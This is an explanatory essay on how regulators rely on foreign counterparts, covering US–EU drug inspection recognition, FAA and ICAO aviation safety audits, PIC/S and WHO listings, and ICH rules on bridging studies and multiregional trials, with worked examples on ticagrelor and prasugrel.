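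The annex required the two sides to consider including vaccines and plasma-derived medicines by July 2022. They did, and the FDA put off its decision to July 2025 to allow further assessment. As of June 2026, the EMA still lists both as undecided.

The FDA's recognition is also limited to routine inspections of factories whose products are already on sale. Before approving a new drug, the FDA may inspect the factory to check that the data in the application are authentic and that the plant can make the product as described. Congress amended the law in December 2022 so that agreements can also help with these pre-approval inspections. The FDA says it will share and use pre-approval inspections only after both sides thoroughly understand each other's programmes. For now, it uses routine European inspection reports to help decide whether it needs to do a pre-approval inspection.

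### Why approvals are harder to share

Most of what an inspection report describes about a factory would be the same whoever visited. But approving a drug means deciding whether its benefits justify its risks, and two competent authorities can look at the same trial and disagree about that.

The FDA and the EMA disagreed over lecanemab, a drug that slows the decline of people with early Alzheimer's disease but can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. The FDA gave it full approval in July 2023. A year later the EMA's scientific committee recommended refusing it because it judged the delay in decline too small to justify the danger. After a re-examination, the committee supported the drug for a narrower group, excluding people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of bleeding. The FDA had left those patients eligible, with a prominent warning. Automatic recognition in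 2023 would have given European patients the drug nearly two years earlier, but it would also have exposed the higher-risk group that the EMA later excluded. Whether that would have been better depends on how much weight one gives to delaying the disease by a few months compared with a small chance of serious harm.

Local conditions can also affect approval decisions. The National Academies give the example of skin medicines in Australia and New Zealand, where regulators might decide differently from those in cooler climates because of the strong sunlight and high rates of skin cancer.

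Disagreements like the one over lecanemab are unusual. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki et al., 2020) looked at 107 applications that both agencies had decided. The agencies agreed on whether to approve the drug in more than 90% of cases. When they disagreed about approval or about which patients should get the drug, it was usually because they had drawn different conclusions about how well it worked. Sometimes they had also seen different data, because companies do not always apply to both agencies at the same time.

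The high rate of agreement between the two agencies is a strong argument that much of the second review changes nothing, but a weaker one for abolishing it. Companies prepare these applications knowing that two demanding agencies will read them, and the agencies might agree less often if companies could choose the more lenient one. The rate also leaves out drugs that a company submitted to only one agency, perhaps because it expected the other to refuse.

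American law also prevents the FDA from accepting an EU authorisation in place of its own finding, although it can read the European assessment. The FDA must refuse a new drug without "substantial evidence" that it works, and the power Congress granted in 2012 covers foreign inspections but not foreign approvals. The EU likewise has no shortcut for drugs that the FDA has approved.

Liability gives officials another reason for caution. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine sued the US government for licensing it. The Supreme Court held that the government's immunity for discretionary judgements does not apply when officials skip a check that the law requires. A regulator that waived its own review without clear legal authority would risk a similar lawsuit. Even where nobody can sue, the regulator has to explain to the public why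 it let in a drug that hurt people, and European approval alone would be a weak justification.

The FDA and EMA still cooperate closely. They exchange confidential information and hold regular discussions on subjects such as gene therapy, sometimes with Canadian and Japanese regulators. The National Academies committee wanted governments to explore agreements that cover safety and efficacy as well as manufacturing.

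### Where approvals do cross borders

EU countries have gone furthest in recognising each other's drug approvals. Under the EU's mutual recognition procedure, a company with a marketing authorisation in one country can ask others to recognise it. They have 90 days after receiving the first country's assessment, and can object only if they see a potential serious risk to public health. If the countries cannot settle the objection within 60 days, the EMA gives an opinion and the Commission makes a binding decision. No one can impose a decision under the US–EU inspection annex, because its joint committee can act only by unanimous consent. Even inside the EU, the procedure mostly handles generics and other established medicines. Many new drugs, including those for cancer, have to go through the EMA's central review, so the hardest judgements are made in a single European decision and don't depend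 on countries recognising each other's approvals.

Britain opened its International Recognition Procedure in January 2024, after leaving the EU system. A company can apply with an approval from the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland or Singapore. The British regulator set itself a target of 60 days for straightforward applications and 110 for more complicated ones, compared with up to 210 for a full national assessment. Despite its name, the procedure is a form of reliance, because the regulator can still refuse a drug that was approved elsewhere. The FDA does not give British approvals similar treatment.

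Under Project Orbis, which the FDA launched in 2019 with Australia and Canada, companies submit a cancer drug to several authorities at about the same time. The authorities discuss their reviews as they go, but each makes its own decision. *Project Orbis: Global Collaborative Review Program* (De Claro et al., 2020) reported that in the first year the authorities received 60 applications from 16 projects and granted 38 approvals. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at its partners. Companies typically applied to the partners less than a month after applying to the FDA. Much of the benefit for patients outside the United States probably came from that early filing, since each authority still did its own review.

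## How does a state check a foreign regulator instead of its products?

Before the FDA could stop visiting European drug factories, it had to examine the inspectors who would take its place. Aviation and medicines authorities often check each other this way because there are far more airlines and factories than regulators. The FDA joined PIC/S, the international network of drug inspectorates, in 2011. PharmTech's *FDA Obtains Sought-After PIC/S Membership* quoted Brenda Holman, an FDA director, on why it joined: "One agency cannot inspect the whole world."

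An auditor who visits a foreign regulator can find out whether it has the legal power to ground an airline or shut a factory, how many trained inspectors it employs, and whether they followed up the faults they recorded. The auditor can also watch them at work. But a good report on the regulator doesn't establish that any particular aircraft or batch of pills is safe. A visit of a few days also shows little about how inspectors behave when no auditor is watching, or whether the regulator would act against a state-owned airline.

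### The FAA's one-week assessment

A foreign airline that wants to fly to the United States applies to the Department of Transportation, which asks the FAA whether the airline's home authority can supervise it. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes the agency's procedure for answering, which dates from August 1992. The FAA usually starts an assessment when an airline applies from a country with a poor rating or none, according to slides from FAA (2018). Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*, reported a five-day audit in Kazakhstan that could allow Air Astana to fly to the United States.

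The FAA can also reassess a country at any time if it suspects standards have slipped. It may rate a country without a visit if it has other reliable information.

The visiting team normally consists of a leader, safety inspectors and a lawyer, and it stays for about a week. The foreign authority answers a long checklist, and the team verifies the answers, as FAA (2022) describes. The questions follow eight "critical elements" that ICAO expects of any aviation authority:

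1. an aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records
2. detailed operating regulations
3. an authority with enough staff and money
4. qualified and trained technical personnel
5. guidance and equipment for those personnel
6. checks on airlines, pilots and others before they receive a licence or certificate
7. continued inspection afterwards
8. a procedure for resolving safety problems, with enforcement if necessary

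A country that satisfies all eight elements gets Category 1, and a country that fails any of them gets Category 2. If the first results are bad, the FAA holds "final discussions" in which the country's authority can show how it is correcting the faults.

Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but cannot add new ones, and those that don't yet fly there cannot start. The FAA does not examine the safety of individual airlines, so a well-run airline can be kept from expanding there because its government employs too few inspectors. A careless airline can also benefit from its regulator's good rating.

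### Mexico's downgrades

The FAA has put Mexico in Category 2 twice. The first downgrade, in 2010, lasted four months. The second took effect on 25 May 2021, after a reassessment that had begun the previous October. The FAA said that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO's minimum standards in several areas, but it did not publish the detailed findings.

Mexican airlines kept their existing flights but could not open new routes to the United States. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own flight codes, so the downgrade hurt Delta as well as its partner Aeroméxico. The FAA sent experts to help the Mexican regulator, and Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023. The FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September that year, almost 28 months after taking it away.

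The FAA reviewed Mexico's regulator again less than three years later, from 10 to 14 August 2026, according to ejecentral's *México enfrenta riesgo de bajar a Categoría 2 en aviación civil* (2026). El Financiero's *EU detecta fallas clave en la AFAC y enciende alertas* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the regulator was doing badly on English, staffing and budget. Mexico has kept Category 1 for now but must resolve 21 observations before a final decision in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026).

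If the unnamed sources are right, a change in the law cannot fix two of the weaknesses for long. Even after passing an aviation act, a government has to fund inspectors' salaries every year. The threat of a downgrade seems to get governments to act, though Mexico's history suggests the effect can fade once the rating is restored.

### ICAO's scores

ICAO audits national authorities on the same eight elements, but gives them a score instead of a pass or fail. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, describes the method. Auditors worked from 790 "protocol questions", each tied to one critical element and one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. If the state cannot produce enough evidence that it complies, the auditors mark the question "not satisfactory". The score, called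 effective implementation, is then:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose 50 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country because it builds no aircraft. If its answers to 555 of the remaining 740 are satisfactory, it scores 75%. The average score at the end of 2024 was 68.67%, up from 62.47% a decade earlier.

Every question counts equally in the overall score, so lacking a procedure for filing amendments lowers it as much as failing to inspect airlines. ICAO therefore also calculates one score from "priority" questions, those with a significant effect on flight safety, and another from the last three critical elements, which cover what the authority does rather than what it has on paper.

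Auditors can also raise a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an airline or another certificate holder operate without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. If the state does not fix the problem quickly, ICAO alerts its other members. ICAO published such a concern about Thailand in June 2015 because of how the country certified its airlines, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 that December. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, after Thailand had recertified its airlines. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, because that rating required Thailand to meet all eight elements, not just resolve the urgent danger ICAO had identified.

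The eight elements would also be a reasonable starting point for checking a government body that tests AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has technical staff and tests, but it has no legal powers or agreed rules to enforce, so it would fail the first, second and last elements.

### Joining the club of drug inspectorates

PIC/S assesses drug inspectorates before it admits them. Under its *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025), an applicant fills in a questionnaire, assesses itself against a checklist of 78 indicators, sends supporting documents and pays a fee (24,000 Swiss francs in 2025). A rapporteur from a member inspectorate leads the review of the paperwork.

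A team then visits to study the applicant's system for managing the quality of its own work and to watch its inspectors carry out at least two factory inspections. Watching the inspections is the best part of the process because the team can see whether an inspector notices a fault that the team has also noticed, although the inspectors know they are being watched. After the visit, the applicant corrects any weaknesses and the existing members vote, all of whom must consent.

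Joining PIC/S should take no more than six years. Jordan took about five, applying in January 2021, receiving its visit in April 2025 and becoming the 57th member in January 2026, according to PIC/S. PIC/S can skip the visit if two of its members have assessed the applicant under other programmes in the past five years.

The FDA found applying to PIC/S hard. It began in June 2005. Each of its divisions filled in its own part of the form and, as Holman told an industry meeting, "threw it back over the wall to PIC/S". Sorting out the answers took several years, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA joins PIC/S after 5 year review* (2011). PIC/S inspected the agency in August 2010, accepted it in November and admitted it on 1 January 2011. *FDA's membership of PIC/S*, an article on a later speech by the agency's commissioner, suggests that the FDA benefited from the application process before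 it joined. Since one of the world's best-funded medicines authorities needed more than five years, another applicant's slow progress is not in itself evidence that its inspectors are bad.

PIC/S also reassesses its members, under a programme that began in 2000. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists the FDA as due for reassessment by a team from Canada, Denmark and Norway. PIC/S combined this reassessment with the European Commission's audit of the FDA and moved the visit from October 2023 to April 2024. Other reassessments were delayed much longer. South Africa's had been postponed several times since 2019, partly because of the pandemic and partly at South Africa's request.

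PIC/S members do not have to accept each other's inspections. PharmTech's *Inside PIC/S* explains that sharing reports is voluntary and that the authority receiving a report decides how to use it. The FDA still assessed EU inspectorates before July 2019, although most of them were already fellow members. When PIC/S asked members what stopped them from relying on each other's inspections, the main barrier among the 35 that replied was national law. In its survey of inspections in 2025, the European drug industry association EFPIA called on inspectorates to use tools such as PIC/S systematically to avoid duplicate visits.

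### China's application

China's NMPA started the preliminary stage of PIC/S accession in September 2021 (Zhou, *NMPA Plans to Start PIC/S Accession Procedure in 2023*, 2023). It applied for full membership on 22 September 2023, and PIC/S (2023) announced in November that China had become an applicant. The NMPA said it would use the process to improve its inspection system and train its inspectors (China Daily, *NMPA Becomes the Applicant for PIC/S*, 2023).

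PIC/S had not announced a decision by mid-November 2026, so China still appears to be an applicant. The six-year limit would expire around November 2029, though PIC/S can pause the countdown for up to a year and make exceptions by consensus.

The size of the Chinese system is one difficulty. The NMPA is applying on behalf of all the Chinese authorities that enforce the manufacturing rules, including provincial ones, so PIC/S has to be satisfied with the whole system, not just the national inspectorate. In 2023, PIC/S told Armenia to prepare a new application because the original covered only one of the bodies involved.

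The other difficulty is that every member must agree, so China's application could be blocked by the United States or by Taiwan, whose authority is a member under the name Chinese Taipei. Kathleen Sinninger, an FDA official, chairs PIC/S for 2026 and 2027 (PIC/S, 2025), but the chair cannot admit an applicant alone. Citeline's *China-US Health Regulatory Dialogue In Crosshairs Amid Biden-Xi Summit* described the application as a rare chance to revive contact between the two countries' health regulators, and warned that domestic political pressure could spoil it. Politics can interfere even without a veto. PIC/S froze Russia's application in 2022 because the war in Ukraine kept assessors from travelling to Russia.

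Even if China is admitted, the FDA would not have to accept any Chinese inspection reports. But it would gain a detailed assessment of the Chinese inspectorates by a team led by a French official, Jacques Morénas, which would at least be a better starting point than the NMPA's description of itself.

### WHO's list of trusted authorities

PIC/S covers manufacturing inspections. WHO examines medicines authorities more broadly, including how they approve drugs, oversee clinical trials and watch for side effects. It grades them on four levels of maturity. An authority at level one has only some elements of a regulatory system, one at level three has a stable and well-functioning system, and one at level four also keeps improving it.

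An authority must reach at least level three before it can apply to become a WHO Listed Authority. WHO then evaluates its performance, for instance by reading its assessments of medicines or observing its inspections. Each listing covers particular functions and types of product, so WHO could list an authority for factory inspections but not for clinical trials. This resembles the FDA's partial recognition of Slovakia.

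WHO designed the list to replace the label "stringent regulatory authority", which depended largely on whether a country had belonged to ICH, the body that writes common technical guidelines. Buyers could learn little from ICH membership about how well an authority did its work, and the label excluded good authorities that had never joined. South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland were the first on the new list, in October 2023. The FDA and the EU's network of authorities followed in May 2024, and Canada, Japan and Britain in August 2025, which brought the total to 39. China was not among them, although WHO had rated its vaccine regulation at level three in 2022.

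International agencies that buy medicines for poorer countries and smaller regulators that lack the staff for full reviews can use the WHO list to decide whose approvals to trust. WHO also draws on listed authorities' work in its own programme for vetting medicines. IFPMA's *Advancing GMP inspection reliance from pilots to practice* (2026), a position paper from the research-based drug industry, names both the WHO list and PIC/S as foundations for relying on foreign factory inspections. IFPMA's members would save money if regulators relied on these inspections.

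### Do good scores mean fewer accidents?

The evidence that ICAO's audits improve safety is weak. ICAO's report compares fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 with the number projected from traffic growth and the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999. Actual accidents fell while the projection rose, and ICAO concludes that its audits, together with other factors such as better technology, improved safety.

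That comparison has no control group. The projection assumes that without audits the accident rate would never have fallen below the lowest level it reached before 1999, although engineers were making aircraft safer the whole time. A control group would be hard to find, since ICAO has audited 187 of its 193 members. The six it has never audited, such as Somalia, Yemen and Tuvalu, differ from the rest in too many other ways.

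A better study would check whether a country's score predicts its later accidents, after allowing for income, traffic and the age of its fleet. Even that would be difficult because fatal accidents are so rare. A country with 100,000 flights a year and a risk of one fatal accident per million flights would average one such accident every ten years, with about a 37% chance of having none in that time. If bad oversight doubled the risk, the chance of having none would still be about 14%. Researchers would have to pool data from many countries over many years, and by then most of the scores would be out of date.

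A state's score can change a lot between audits. ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits over the past ten years. Scores rose in 50 pairs, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15, including 21 falls of 15 points or more. ICAO reads the overall gain as a sign that its audits help. The falls are at least as important to a state deciding whether to rely on an old audit. Either oversight can deteriorate quickly, or the score depends partly on which auditors came and what they asked.

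The figures also lend some support to the complaint that audits reward paperwork. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score for the first five elements, which cover laws, rules, organisation, staff and guidance, rose by 9.6 points, while the average for the three covering licensing, inspection and resolving safety problems rose by only 3.7. In West and Central Africa, legislation scored 83% in 2024, above the world average, but resolving safety problems scored 36%. The audit did detect that gap, although the overall score doesn't show it, and ICAO has since rewritten some questions to focus more on performance.

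Figures like ICAO's are harder to find for medicines. PIC/S assesses how an inspectorate works, not how many defective medicines get past it. To test whether its assessments predict quality, researchers would have to buy medicines from factories under different inspectorates and analyse them in a laboratory, preferably without the factories knowing. Until someone does that on a large scale, the case for these audits rests mainly on the plausible idea that an inspectorate without trained staff or legal powers will miss more defective medicines.

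### How often, and how openly?

ICAO carried out about 40 audits and six narrower ones in the three years to 2024. At that pace, it would need more than 14 years to visit every member. It partly makes up for this by checking states' corrections between audits, sometimes remotely, but the remote checks mostly cover only laws and written procedures. States asked to postpone ten activities in the same period.

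Funding is another weakness. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found that the regular budget included no money to maintain or develop the online system the audits depend on. ICAO had covered some of the cost with one-off contributions from surpluses in another fund.

Publication of audit results has improved slowly. By mid-2008 every member had agreed to post them online, but each could choose between the full report and a one-page chart (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). The FAA publishes its ratings, which are easy to understand but don't show whether a Category 2 country narrowly failed one element or failed all eight.

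### Who has the power to judge?

| Scheme | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| FAA assessment | One state | Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot expand in the United States |
| ICAO audit | An international body | A score or a warning, on which other states may act |
| PIC/S accession | All existing members, unanimously | Membership, with no duty to accept reports |
| WHO listing | An international body | Buyers and regulators may rely on the authority's work |

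The FAA's judgement has the most immediate effect because airlines want access to the American market. This also raises the suspicion that the United States uses safety ratings to protect its own airlines or punish other governments. The FAA can reply that it applies ICAO's standards instead of American ones and publishes its checklist. Its ratings also don't simply follow American foreign policy. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed China in Category 1 and Bangladesh in Category 2 in April 2025. China's rating covers how it supervises its airlines and does not commit the FAA to accepting aircraft designed there.

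ICAO, the model for some proposals to certify countries' AI regulation, cannot close a market. Its audits have more force when a state with a large market acts on them, as the United States did with Thailand through the FAA. PIC/S members can refuse to admit a regulator, but they cannot make each other use the inspections of regulators they admit. PIC/S has an advantage for a country that resents being judged by a stronger one, because the FDA had to go through the same admission process as everyone else, and officials from much smaller countries return to check on it.

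## When does evidence gathered in one population count in another?

An audit can show that a foreign authority supervises clinical trials well, but not that a drug that worked in Texas will work the same way in Osaka, where patients may weigh less, carry different genes and take other medicines. According to ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), authorities often dealt with this doubt by asking companies to repeat much or all of their clinical research locally. Many drugs behave much the same everywhere, and for those the repetition delayed treatment and wasted money.

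### The rules that had to come first

ICH began in 1990 with regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States as members. Other regulators have joined since, including China's in 2017. Experts draft a guideline, outsiders comment on it, and the regulators adopt a final text. ICH cannot enforce that text, so each authority has to implement it. The United States implemented the ethnic-factors guideline, E5, in June 1998 through FDA's *E5 Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*, and Japan's health ministry issued its version that August. E17, a later guideline on trials in several regions, took effect in the EU in June 2018, seven months after ICH adopted it, according to EMA's *ICH guideline E17 on general principles for planning and design* (2017).

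A regulator needs to trust a foreign trial before it can ask whether the patients resemble its own. ICH therefore has guidelines on how to run a trial (good clinical practice), analyse it and report it, and a common format for the application file. Without them, a reviewer in Tokyo who saw few side effects in a foreign trial could not tell whether the patients had tolerated the drug well or their doctors had kept poor records. Japan also wants to be able to check trials itself, so the health ministry's notification *Basic principles on Global Clinical Trials* (MHLW, 2007) requires every country and clinic in a global trial to accept Japanese audits.

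### When a drug needs a bridging study

Under E5, a regulator first asks whether the file meets local requirements, wherever the data came from, and then whether the foreign results apply to its population. Two kinds of ethnic factor could stop them from applying. Intrinsic factors are characteristics of the patients, such as genes, age, weight and liver function. Extrinsic factors come from their surroundings and include diet, smoking, medical practice, how doctors define a disease and how researchers run trials.

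Some drugs are much more sensitive to these factors than others. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if a small change in dose has a large effect, if the useful range of doses is narrow, or if the body breaks the drug down mainly through one pathway. Clopidogrel, which stops blood platelets from clumping, has two other properties on ICH's list. It is inactive until an enzyme in the body converts it, and that enzyme varies genetically. About 65% of East Asian patients carry a variant that weakens the enzyme, compared with 30% of Caucasian patients, according to Sarma and O’Donoghue (2015), in *PHILO*. No single property determines whether a drug is sensitive, and ICH leaves the final assessment to judgement.

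A bridging study is a small extra trial that tests whether foreign clinical results hold in the new population. What the regulator should ask for depends on the drug and on how far the two regions differ:

| Situation | Usual request |
|---|---|
| The drug is insensitive, and medical practice and trial conduct are similar | No bridging study |
| The drug is sensitive, but the populations are similar and related drugs are well known in both | No bridging study |
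| The drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but medical practice is similar and the type of drug is familiar | A short study of a measurable effect, such as blood pressure |
| The dose is in doubt, the type of drug is unfamiliar, medical practice differs, or the regulator has little experience with trials from that region | A controlled clinical trial |

If a study shows that patients in the new region respond similarly to the drug, the foreign data count there too. If those patients need a different dose, the data can often still count, as long as that dose gives much the same balance of benefit and harm. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company has to run more trials.

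A regulator may also want a separate safety study. ICH suggests about 300 patients to detect a serious side effect that affects 1% of patients. The chance that none of the 300 has it is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

ICH accepted that regulators with little experience of foreign data might ask for bridging studies even for drugs insensitive to ethnic factors, and hoped the need would lessen. Some of the early demand for local data was therefore due to regulators' inexperience rather than biological differences between populations.

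### Two heart drugs in Japan

After a heart attack, doctors give patients aspirin with either clopidogrel or a newer alternative, ticagrelor. The main evidence for ticagrelor comes from PLATO, a trial of 18,624 patients. *A new paradigm shift in antithrombotic therapy* summarises the trial, in which ticagrelor reduced the combined rate of heart attack, stroke and death from vascular causes by about 16%. But PLATO had no patients in Japan and few in South Korea or Taiwan, so regulators asked for a bridging trial.

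*Ticagrelor vs. Clopidogrel in Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese Patients* (Goto, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reported the results of that trial, PHILO. PHILO used PLATO's design and definitions, but its 801 patients were too few to detect a difference between the drugs. The planners expected only about 33 heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths among the Japanese patients, enough at best to rule out a 67% increase in risk.

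| Ticagrelor compared with clopidogrel | PLATO | PHILO |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or vascular death | 9.8% and 11.7% | 9.0% and 6.3% |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.84 (0.77–0.92) | 1.47 (0.88–2.44) |
| Major bleeding | 11.6% and 11.2% | 10.3% and 6.8% |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.04 (0.95–1.13) | 1.54 (0.94–2.53) |

A hazard ratio below 1 favours ticagrelor. In PHILO the drug looked worse on both measures, but its plausible effects on heart attacks, strokes and deaths ranged from a 12% reduction to a 144% increase, so the trial did not rule out even the 67% increase.

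Goto and colleagues suggested that the small sample, the low number of events and differences between the two groups could explain the result. Type 2 diabetes, for example, affected 38% of the ticagrelor patients and 31% of the others. Sarma and O'Donoghue thought this explanation probable, and pointed out that the 1,106 Asian patients in PLATO had benefited about as much as everyone else. They warned Japanese doctors against avoiding the drug because of PHILO.

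They may have been too quick to dismiss it. A rough comparison of the two hazard ratios suggests that if ticagrelor worked equally well in both populations, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 3% of the time, though this ignores the differences between PHILO's groups. Later evidence also supports the warning about bleeding. *Comparison of Clinical Outcomes Between Ticagrelor and Clopidogrel in Acute Coronary Syndrome*, which pooled several trials including PHILO, found 81% higher odds of bleeding with ticagrelor in East Asian patients. In Caucasian patients the increase was 9%, which could have been due to chance.

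In May 2016 a Japanese advisory committee put ticagrelor's approval on hold, according to Jiho's *AZ’s Ticagrelor, Boehringer’s Triple Combo Fail to Clear MHLW Advisory Panel* (2016). Japan later approved the drug, but limits its use in acute heart patients to those who cannot easily take another antiplatelet drug with aspirin, according to PMDA's *Summary of Investigation Results* (2022). *Antithrombotic Strategy for Patients with Acute Coronary Syndrome* attributes the restriction to the PHILO trial.

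Prasugrel, a rival drug, fared better. Early studies had found that Asian volunteers had more of its active form in their blood than Caucasian volunteers, even after allowing for body weight. Saito, Isshiki and colleagues (2014), in *Efficacy and Safety of Adjusted-Dose Prasugrel Compared With Clopidogrel in Japanese Patients*, therefore compared roughly a third of the Western dose with clopidogrel in 1,363 patients. Over 24 weeks, 9.4% of the prasugrel group and 11.8% of the clopidogrel group had a major cardiovascular event (hazard ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.07). Rates of major bleeding were similar.

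That difference was not statistically significant either, but it was in the same direction as the result of the 13,000-patient foreign trial, and Japan approved prasugrel at the lower dose. The bridging trial may still have missed a higher risk of bleeding. *Impact of reduced dose prasugrel vs standard dose clopidogrel* (2020), a study of Japanese patients in ordinary care, found 65% higher odds of bleeding with prasugrel. Doctors had chosen the drug for each patient, so the patients who received prasugrel may have differed in other ways.

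### One trial in several regions

A bridging study usually starts after the foreign trials have finished, so patients in the new region wait longer for the drug. By 2007 Japan was often approving drugs several years after other countries, and MHLW urged companies to include Japanese patients in global trials from an early stage. Japan's participation then rose steadily, according to PMDA's *Basic Principles on Global Clinical Trials (Reference Cases)* (2012), as revised in 2021.

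A multiregional trial runs under one protocol in several regions at once. ICH's *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (E17, 2017) says that such trials may generally become the preferred option for a drug that a company wants to sell in several regions. The company can apply to several authorities at the same time, and researchers can compare regions more fairly because every clinic uses the same definitions, measurements and, in principle, doses.

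A multiregional trial needs enough patients overall to measure the drug's average effect. Dividing them among regions in proportion to how common the disease is in each allows quick recruitment but may leave some regions with very few patients. Enrolling equal numbers in each region makes the regions easier to compare but can slow recruitment badly. ICH recommends a balance between the two, and advises against requiring a statistically significant result in every region because that would make the trial impossibly large.

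Researchers can also pool regions in advance if patients and medical practice are similar enough, as they often are in Canada and the United States. They can pool patients across borders too, such as those who share a gene variant. This often makes more sense than comparing countries, because an apparent difference between regions may have another cause. If a drug works best in severe disease and one region enrols sicker patients, the drug will seem to work better there even if geography has no effect.

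After the trial, statisticians check whether the effect is consistent, which ICH defines as having no clinically relevant differences between regions. They can plot the regional results side by side, adjust for known factors or run a formal test for differences. Formal tests are often unlikely to detect a real difference because each region contributes so few patients.

### How many Japanese patients are enough?

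MHLW, Japan's health ministry, suggests planning a trial so that there is at least an 80% chance that the measured difference between drug and placebo among Japanese patients will be more than half the difference in the whole trial.

To see what this requires, suppose the drug's true effect, δ, is the same everywhere, patients' results vary equally in every region, and Japan provides a share p of the patients.

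1. Let V be the variance of D(all), which measures how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next. Japan has fewer patients, so D(Japan) has a larger variance, V/p.
2. The result passes if D(Japan) − ½D(all) is above zero. On average, this quantity equals δ − ½δ = ½δ.
3. Its variance is V/p + ¼V − V, or V(1/p − 0.75). The subtraction is there because Japanese patients count in both figures, which therefore tend to rise and fall together.
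4. A normally distributed quantity has an 80% chance of being above zero if its average is 0.842 standard deviations above zero. So ½δ must be at least 0.842 × √[V(1/p − 0.75)].
5. Suppose the trial has 90% power at the two-sided 5% level, meaning a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if the drug works as expected. Then δ = (1.960 + 1.282)√V = 3.242√V.
6. Putting this into step 4 and squaring both sides gives 1/p − 0.75 ≤ (1.621 ÷ 0.842)² = 3.71. So 1/p can be at most 4.46, and p must be at least about 22%.

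In a trial of 1,000 patients, about 225 would have to be Japanese. If the trial has only 80% power, 2.802 replaces 3.242 in step 5, the limit falls from 3.71 to 2.77, and the share of patients who must be Japanese rises to about 28%. In MHLW's example, a trial of a few hundred patients, the share is about 20%.

The rule is a fairly weak check. Even if the drug works as well in Japan as elsewhere, the trial will fail the check one time in five. If the drug works only half as well there, a trial with 22% Japanese patients will still pass slightly more than half the time.

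The rule would also be unworkable if every country adopted it, because five regions that each wanted 22% of the patients would need 110% between them. ICH considers this kind of allocation impractical when many regions ask for it.

### When one region disagrees

In PLATO, the region with inconsistent results was North America, which had 1,814 of the trial's patients. In the United States, 11.9% of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack, a stroke or a vascular death, compared with 9.5% on clopidogrel, according to *The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program*. That difference could easily have been due to chance. *Ticagrelor Use in Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports a P value of 0.045 for a test of whether the drug's effect varied by region. If the true effect were the same everywhere, about one trial in 22 would show regional differences at least this large.

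Small regions in a trial often show results that contradict the overall finding. In a trial with 90% power, a region with a tenth of the patients has about a 15% chance of showing the drug doing worse than the control, even if the drug works equally well there. With ten such regions, the chance that at least one shows this is about 80%. A regulator that rejected a drug whenever the results among its own citizens looked bad would reject many good ones.

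But PLATO's analysts identified aspirin as a plausible explanation. More than half of the American patients (53.6%) took at least 300 mg a day, compared with 1.7% elsewhere. Among Americans on these high doses, ticagrelor did worse than the comparison drug, with a hazard ratio of 1.62. For those on 100 mg or less, the ratio was 0.73, close to the result in the rest of the world. Patients outside the United States also did better on ticagrelor if they took less aspirin. *Variation in Patient Profiles and Outcomes in US and Non-US Subgroups* reports that three independent teams thought aspirin might explain part of the difference.

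ICH looks for support such as the same pattern outside the region before it accepts a regional finding. The evidence here is still not strong, because PLATO did not assign aspirin doses at random and patients on high doses may have differed in other ways. Both American hazard ratios also have wide confidence intervals that include 1.

The FDA approved ticagrelor in July 2011 based on PLATO, with its most prominent type of warning against combining the drug with more than 100 mg of aspirin a day. This was sensible given the uncertainty. If aspirin caused the American result, the warning deals with the problem, and if the result was chance, American patients lose little by taking the low doses already common elsewhere. By 2015 the approved American wording described ticagrelor as superior to clopidogrel for at least the first year (FDA, *Approval Package for NDA 22-433/S015*, 2015).

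Later research has not settled whether North Americans benefit less. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes a Canadian trial, TC4, in which patients did about equally well on either drug. But TC4 was small and took place at one centre. It also was not an independent test, because its main analysis used PLATO's North American results as a starting point.

### Known differences and cheap tests

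Evidence carries over most easily when regulators know which factors could change the result and can test for them cheaply. For example, the epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a severe skin reaction in people with a gene variant called HLA-B\*1502. Skerritt, Chan and Chakravarty (2026) report in *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia* that 10–15% of people in southern China and Taiwan carry the variant, but fewer than 1% in Japan and Korea do. A genetic test can identify the individual patients who should avoid the drug, which manages this risk better than a separate trial in each country would.

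Large ethnic differences seem to be rare. Skerritt and colleagues cite a study of 620 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2023. Of the drugs' labels, 6.5% mentioned ethnic differences in how the body handles the drug, 1.6% in safety and 0.6% in effectiveness. Labels can only include differences that somebody looked for in enough patients, so the real figures may be higher. Skerritt and colleagues conclude that regulators rarely have a scientific reason to require local patients. At least one of them works for Eli Lilly, a drug company with an interest in running fewer local trials.

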